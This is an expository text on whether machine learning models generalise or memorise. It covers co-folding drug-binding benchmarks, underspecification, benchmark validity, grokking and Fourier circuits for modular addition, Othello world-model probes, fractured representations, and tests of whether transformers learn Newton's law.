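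### Drug molecules in familiar pockets

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on the surface of a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it. They learn from structures that laboratories have measured and published. A model could do well by learning which forces hold molecules in place, or by reproducing how similar molecules sit in similar pockets in its training data.

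Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on 2,600 structures that appeared after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was on average within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position and its predicted distances to the protein were accurate enough.

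They also compared every test structure with the training data. To score similarity, they multiplied the share of the pocket that the two structures have in common by how much their molecules overlap in shape and chemical features. If a training structure shares 90% of the pocket but its molecule overlaps by only 40%, the similarity is 36%. Two structures therefore count as similar only if a similar molecule sits in a similar pocket in a similar way.

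All four models were less accurate on structures less similar to their training data. IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, puts the success rate for the most novel positions at about 20%. This figure is imprecise because Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the test, has only 76 structures in its least similar group, which gives a Hoeffding margin of about 16 points. The steady decline over the whole range is better evidence than this one figure.

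Škrinjar and colleagues checked several other explanations. The decline remained when they kept only one structure from each group of closely related ones. The models tended to find the right pocket but put the molecule in it wrongly, so finding the pocket wasn't the main difficulty. Even among test structures with a similarity of only 30% to 40%, the closest training structure shared more than 80% of the pocket on average. The models did better with molecules that occur in many different proteins, which suggests that more varied examples help.

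More data of the usual kind did not seem to improve predictions for structures unlike the training data. Boltz-2 had nearly two more years of training data, with over 25,000 additional entries. This made more of the test structures similar to something it had trained on, but it was no better at predicting the dissimilar ones. Another version, Boltz-1x, steers its predictions away from physically impossible arrangements, such as overlapping atoms. Its structures were more plausible, but its accuracy depended just as much on similarity to the training data.

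Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise the positions of molecules. The decline on unfamiliar structures doesn't prove this by itself, since those structures might also be harder for a model that had learned some of the physics. Changing only the pocket is a more direct test.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters et al., 2025) did this by altering the parts of the protein that hold the molecule, so that the molecule should no longer fit or be attracted to the pocket. Other tests altered the molecule instead. The models still tended to put the molecule in its original position, though they sometimes moved it part of the way out. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, even when no good position exists, but one that had learned the relevant forces would have little reason to choose the old position once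 the changes had removed what made it favourable. The robot's world model in the previous section similarly predicted the usual next step whatever action it received.

The models can still be useful for drug discovery. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on 557 molecules bound to one protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratories determined all of these structures after the models' training data ended, and each model placed more than half of the molecules to within 2 ångströms. Because all 557 bind to the same protein, the result is little evidence of how the models do on unfamiliar pockets. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that co-folding models generally do better than conventional methods but have trouble with new binding positions. According to *We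 Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, a post on Pat Walters's blog, the newer models PEARL and OF3p have the same trouble on Škrinjar and colleagues' test.

### Equal scores, different models

In the two-hospital example, the marker was a better guide than the sign in the lungs, so a learner had to use the marker to do as well as possible on the original hospital's scans. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. One of its examples is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rely on information that isn't in the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would do worse on the test.

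Suppose that the sign in the lungs is also right 95% of the time. The marker rule and the sign rule then get the same test score. Which rule the model learns may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the random starting values of its parameters. At the other hospital, the sign rule is still right 95% of the time, but the marker rule is right only 50% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

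They show how this can happen even with a model of the correct form. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how long an infected person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data reveal this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

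The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ days and with $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$ days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 4.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 48%. The forecast depends on which values the fitting procedure happened to start from. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two versions, but more data from the same early weeks would not help much.

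D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, that had already learned from 300 million other images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

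| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Much brighter | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's ImageNet score did not reliably predict how well it would do on the altered images. Larger networks trained on more data did better on average but still differed from one another.

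Underspecification explains only the differences between copies. All the copies of ResNet-50 lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, and this common loss must come from something they share, such as the training images or the design of the network.

The same experiment with language models shows that chance can affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Their scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated sentences such as "a nurse is walking" or "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation was 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others.

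Researchers in one study trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The versions' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two versions gave nearly equally reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera. A hospital that tests one version on its own equipment therefore can't assume that a retrained version with the same score on the ordinary test set will behave the same way.

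The remedy depends on which problem the developer has. If a shortcut is the best available predictor on the training source, removing it lowers the test score, and the developer has to accept that loss to do better elsewhere. If the procedure is underspecified, some other model with the same test score avoids the problem. The developer can look for it with additional tests, or change the training to favour such models, without necessarily losing accuracy on the original source.

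### When a shortcut is good enough

One could defend the pneumonia network's use of the hospital as evidence. If a third of the scans at one hospital show pneumonia and about one in a hundred at another, the hospital is relevant, and a doctor would also take it into account. The marker in the invented example also predicts the disease at the hospital that uses it. An insurer can use Halley's annuity table without knowing why people die, just as a model can predict orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

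This defence is correct as long as conditions stay the same. A shortcut is a real statistical relationship, and a good score on new inputs from the same source is evidence that the relationship holds there. The score doesn't support the claim that it also holds elsewhere, because the model was not tested on inputs from other sources.

Even within one hospital, a new scanner or a change in who takes the pictures can break the link. Using the model can also break it. If doctors stop drawing around suspicious spots because the model now examines the photographs first, the ink will disappear from the model's inputs.

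A relationship can also hold everywhere and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the condition by recognising the tube, which would work at any hospital that uses this treatment. But it would detect patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and could miss those who had just arrived at the emergency department. Testing separately on patients without a tube would reveal this fault, while testing at more hospitals would not. However, someone would first have to suspect that the network might be relying on the tube.

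### From a score to a claim about a capability

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out what else has to be true before a test score supports a broader claim. It writes the argument as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ stands for the additional assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the study of such assumptions, because they have to ask whether an intelligence test, say, measures intelligence. The table applies the paper's five kinds of validity to a network that detects pneumonia.

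| Kind of validity | Conclusion | Additional assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | It will do as well on more scans from the same source | The test scans are independent of the network and of one another, come from that source, and are numerous enough |
| External | It will do as well at other hospitals | Performance stays much the same across the relevant hospitals and ways of scoring |
| Content | It can detect pneumonia | The labels describe pneumonia, the scans represent its various forms, and the score reflects how well a model detects it |
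| Consequential | It will be useful in a clinic | The score weighs errors by their real costs, and the test resembles the clinic's work |
| Auxiliary | No model could do much better | Developers have tried sufficiently different models with enough data, and the data include all the relevant information |

Conclusions lower in the table usually also need assumptions from the rows above. The marker rule has internal validity, since 95% is an accurate estimate for the original hospital, but it lacks external validity. A network that recognises chest tubes might pass a test of external validity at many hospitals, but it fails on content validity because a test full of treated patients doesn't represent the task of finding untreated ones.

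The paper recommends stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, this leads to a conclusion like Hardt's, that the ranking of the models carries over to other image tests but their error rates do not. One reason to distrust the error rates is that ImageNet is an odd sample of the task. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, and about a fifth of its images have several plausible labels, although the test records only one.

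Interpreting a low score also requires additional assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds from surveys of their families, and all of them did badly. The best score for school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect prediction. Later interviews with 40 of the families found influences that the surveys had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. The low scores therefore don't establish that such outcomes are unpredictable in principle, a possibility some researchers had raised.

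Claims about the capabilities of language models are harder to support, because terms like "legal reasoning" cover many related skills. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a test can go wrong by leaving out important parts of the capability or by producing scores that depend on something else. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice law exam is usually correct, a model can score well by choosing it.

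One check, which psychologists call convergent validity, is whether a model's scores on the exam agree with its scores on other tests of the same or related skills. A model that chooses the longest option would do badly if it had to write its own answers. Another check, discriminant validity, is whether the exam scores are unrelated to scores on tests of skills that have nothing to do with law. This is hard to apply to language models. The same model may do well on law and medicine exams because both have the same flaw, or because both require careful reading and a good knowledge of technical terms. A researcher can test which explanation is right by shortening the correct options without changing their meaning and seeing whether the model still chooses them.

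## Can the learned rule be found inside a model that does well on new inputs?

A test can't distinguish two rules that give the same answers, but anyone with a model's parameters can try to work out how it computes its output from its input. Researchers have done this most completely for small neural networks trained on modular addition. The sum $a + b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$. For example, hours on a clock add modulo 12. Dividing $9 + 5$ by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

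### A delayed jump in test accuracy

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to fill gaps in tables of such operations. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

In one run, a network trained on half of all possible divisions modulo 97 fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 parameter updates. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues call this late improvement grokking. A developer who stopped after 50,000 updates would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training data, which would have been an accurate description of how it performed at that point.

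Grokking depends on a narrow choice of settings. Power and colleagues found that the training and test curves stay closer together with more training data. For one operation, a network trained on 25% to 30% of the table typically took 40% to 50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. For another, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, no network generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. Researchers who want to study the delay therefore keep the training set small. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses only 20% of the pairs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so not all training goes through it.

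### Addition with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network was trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

The network places the numbers around a circle. The number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $k = 1$, the numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ go round the circle once, and with $k = 2$ they go round twice. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles. It doesn't need a separate step to subtract $p$, because subtracting $p$ changes the angle by whole turns, which leaves the point on the circle unchanged.

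The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Then it gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is a sum over several frequencies of

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

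A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo $p$, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The first identity gives $(-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) = -0.223$, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The table gives the scores of all seven answers for each of the three distinct frequencies with modulus 7.

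| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly. With a modulus of 113, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is near the peak of all five waves.

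Wave patterns in the parameters could still be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to check. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the connections that carry the five waves from the last layer of neurons to the scores raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

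This is stronger evidence than a test score. The method gives the right answer for every pair, so it explains why the network does well on pairs that were not in the training data.

### The rule comes before the score

Nanda and colleagues also checked when during training the method appeared. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, and the training loss with those five removed. Removing them should raise the training loss only slightly if the network has memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

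| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the long middle period, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the network was gradually shifting from recalling the training answers to computing them with trigonometry. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised part still added noise to the scores, which hid the general method's effect on new pairs.

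The memorised part then faded, probably because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update. The trigonometric method gets a low loss with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising one, a circuit being a part of the network that carries out one computation. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar measure did not grok. But weight decay can't always be necessary, because Power and colleagues' million-update run didn't use it.

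At epoch 9,000, the test score correctly showed that the network did badly on new pairs, but it would have been a mistake to take it as a measure of everything the network had learned. It would also be a mistake to treat these measurements as a way to predict a jump in test accuracy, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and then looked for them in earlier versions. They say they have no general way to predict when test accuracy will rise, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work even for a network with a single layer.

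### How general is the circuit?

More recent papers examine whether other networks learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, on a version of the task that used images instead of symbols. The model also grokked and used trigonometric identities to combine periodic features. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks, including six trained with between 5% and 30% of their labels corrupted. According to its title, the algorithmic structure appears before grokking, which is the order Nanda and colleagues found.

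The details vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that simple one-layer networks use every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), whereas one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings can also produce a different circuit. The paper argues that one abstract algorithm underlies these variations.

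If training settings affect which circuit emerges, a developer might be able to choose that circuit. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the network's design to leave less room for solutions that don't use waves, which is expected to make the network skip the memorising phase. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) argues that the choice of learning rule can determine which solution the network learns.

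### A board inside the network

In modular addition, the answer depends only on the two numbers being added. In other tasks, it depends on something the input never shows directly, as in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current board, which depends on all the earlier moves.

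In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It was trained to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as C5 or F4, without being given the board, the rules or the colours of the pieces. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

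The researchers then checked whether the network could have memorised the games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they trained another network without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This network could not have memorised any game that began with C5, because it received only lists of moves and none of them started that way. The missing games can still reach some of the same boards as the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

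Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are small models trained to predict some feature from another model's internal activity. Their best probes predicted whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network and about 47% for always answering "empty".

Those probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a more complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels had caused the errors. When they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear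 probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when they used "black" and "white". A black disc belongs to the player to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and a weighted sum can't account for that change. A probe may therefore fail to find a feature only because the researcher described it differently from the way the network computes it.

### Why decoding is not enough

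A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Imagine a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, copies each into an internal quantity, and outputs $2x$. A probe can read $y$ perfectly from the internal activity, although $y$ has no effect on the output. This is why Zech and colleagues needed a further experiment to show that their pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. A powerful probe might even compute the board from traces of the earlier moves when the network itself does not. The poor results on an untrained network make this less likely, though a trained network might keep such traces in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

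Changing the internal activity is a better test. In the invented network, adding 1 to the copy of $y$ doesn't change the output, but adding 1 to the copy of $x$ raises it by 2. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activity until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

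Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg made such changes more simply, by adding a vector that pointed towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per position, with errors always judged against the altered board.

| Study and change | Errors without the change | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, flip a disc on a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
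| Li and colleagues, flip a disc on a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

So the network picked moves that suited a board that did not match the moves it had been given. The second row is particularly good evidence because no game could have produced those boards, so the network could not have copied the answers from similar games.

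This shows that the internal board affects the moves, but not that every move depends on it. From about the middle of the game, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where they found the complete board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might use a simpler rule that needs less of the board. Yet when the researchers changed the internal board in late positions, the predicted moves changed to match, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The researchers suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or makes a rough prediction in its early layers and improves it later using the board.

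A world model also has to describe how the state changes, and the Othello network may do this in a less orderly way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". Under one heuristic, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's discs for the next turn. This heuristic covers only moves to A4 and doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, as the real rule does. Other heuristics must correct its mistakes, since the network hardly ever makes an illegal move. An accurate internal board therefore doesn't imply that the network has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form a person would write down.

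*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the search for an internal representation of the board to several other language models. The next section covers the separate question of whether a network uses such a representation when it learns a new task.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues argue that this kind of disorder may be common in trained networks, and that high scores can hide it. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into several unconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. A network that counted bricks and apples by two separate methods would have a fractured representation of counting. If the type of object interfered with the count, the representation would also be entangled.

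Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time as parents for the next generation. A small neural network generated each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained another network with the same layers, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the picture using gradient descent, the standard method, and its output looked the same.

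The input is only a position, so each neuron's activity over all inputs also forms a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the researchers found no symmetric pattern in any of the 12 layers before the output.

They also varied one parameter at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some parameters opened the mouth or made the skull wink while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the other network, every change they tried produced meaningless distortions.

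Testing the two networks' outputs could not reveal this difference, because the outputs match over the whole picture. The difference could matter if training continues. Suppose one network gives the brightness at horizontal position $x$ as $10 - wx^2$, with $w = 1$. Another uses $10 - w_1x^2$ on the left half and $10 - w_2x^2$ on the right half, with both parameters equal to 1. Their pictures are identical, with a brightness of 6 at $x = 2$. Both networks are then trained on the left half of a new picture, for which the correct value is $w = 2$. The one-parameter network changes the right half as well, and gives 2 at $x = 2$. The two-parameter network still gives 6 there.

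The network with one parameter is right about the half it has never received if the new picture is symmetrical, but the network with two parameters is right if only the left half has changed. Like any inductive bias, an orderly representation therefore helps with new inputs only if they share its regularities.

### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the features in the skull experiment are orderly but mixed together, and seem disorderly only when neurons are viewed one by one. The difference between the networks remained when they looked at the activity along other axes and when they varied many parameters at once in random directions. They also found it in two other pictures and in networks with a more common type of neuron.

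A more serious problem is that the two networks learned from different information. Picbreeder's users chose among pictures over many generations. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before the skull, and a face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before it. The network trained by gradient descent received only the finished picture, and a single skull doesn't show how mouths open. The experiment shows that orderly and disorderly networks can produce the same outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about networks trained on many varied examples. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two, four, eight or even trillions of skulls to see whether its representation becomes unified.

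A network's history seems to matter, as well as the algorithm that changes its parameters. In 2011, researchers ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with a particular picture as the goal, and it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that training towards a single fixed goal is a larger part of the problem than gradient descent.

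There is more reason for optimism in modular addition, where gradient descent replaced memorised answers with a single general method. Kumar and colleagues accept that grokking might repair fractured representations, but note that grokking depends on weight decay and the amount of data. They worry most about subjects at the edge of human knowledge, where training data are scarce.

Their evidence from language models is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 might have learned a single method for adding, or might only have been trained on examples with more kinds of object. If a mistake counts as evidence of a fractured representation but a correct answer doesn't count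 against one, examples like this can't establish whether the representation is fractured. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal computation, as others did with modular addition.

Some researchers have identified the methods language models use for ordinary arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that language models often add by combining heuristics that each work over a limited range of numbers. They also cite a 2025 analysis in which Claude calculated 36 + 59 partly from a rough estimate of the total. A collection of heuristics can still be right on every input if together they cover every case, but it can fail on a new input that none of them covers.

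Later papers have tried to give the hypothesis clearer consequences. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can match on all observations but differ on the effects of an intervention. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links orderly representations to the loss of old abilities that networks often suffer when they learn new ones, which ordinary tests can measure. If the claim in its title holds beyond small networks, developers could compare two models with equal scores by training both on something new and then repeating the old test.

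## Can a model predict new cases accurately without having learned the law behind them?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse, with the sun at one focus. He could predict the planets' positions very accurately, but he could not explain why their orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explains tides and falling objects. Someone who checks only the predicted positions can't tell which method produced them.

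Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeated this history with a transformer in place of the astronomers. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and turned each system into a list of positions at regular intervals. The transformer, which had 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its R² was above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the correct values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

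The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, which gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, that is, they trained it further on a small set of examples, this time with the force as the answer. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

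In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran symbolic regression on five samples to search for a formula that summarises the predictions.

| Sample | Formula that best summarised the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \big/ \left(\frac{1}{r} + m_2\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
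| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these is Newton's law, and three of them leave out the distance. As a control, the researchers used a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions on all five samples.

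Vafa and colleagues say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That seems to read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. The search could combine only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so it may have returned nested cosines simply because the predictions follow no compact formula. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws.

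The control also had an advantage, because it received the masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a star, so a planet's positions don't reveal its mass, which is needed to calculate the force on it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does depend on both. The search still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

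They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten correct force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But the tested models had surely been trained on texts that state Newton's law, so having the formula in the training data was not enough for them to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

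### Testing what a network learns next

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe to test for a world model more generally. They took the idea from the no-free-lunch theorem. A small data set doesn't determine most answers, so the way a learner fills them in reveals its inductive bias.

Their simplest example is a piece that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The input is a list of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The probe works as follows:

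1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the answer 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves with the answers for their final positions.
3. Record the copy's answers to other lists.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the answers to pairs of lists across all the copies.

If the network's learning is based on positions, each copy should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same answer. For "right" and "right, right", the answers should agree only about half of the time, because separate coin tosses set them. The probe never asks whether an answer is correct. It has two scores,

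$$\text{respecting state} = \Pr[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same state}],$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - \Pr[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{different states}],$$

where $\hat m$ is a fine-tuned copy and $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both, because a network that gives every input the same answer respects state perfectly and distinguishes nothing.

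For the orbits, where the answers are numbers, the researchers measured how close two predictions were instead of checking whether they matched exactly. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

They also applied the probe to Othello, using five kinds of network that predict sequences. After training on 20 million games, every network ranked a legal move first more than 99% of the time. The table compares these networks with untrained ones, which started the fine-tuning from random parameters.

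| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained on Othello | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello made four of the five networks better at treating the same board alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer improved at neither. Other researchers had found that this kind of network contained an internal representation of the board that affected its choice of moves. A network can apparently use such a representation for the task it was trained on and still not rely on it when learning a new task.

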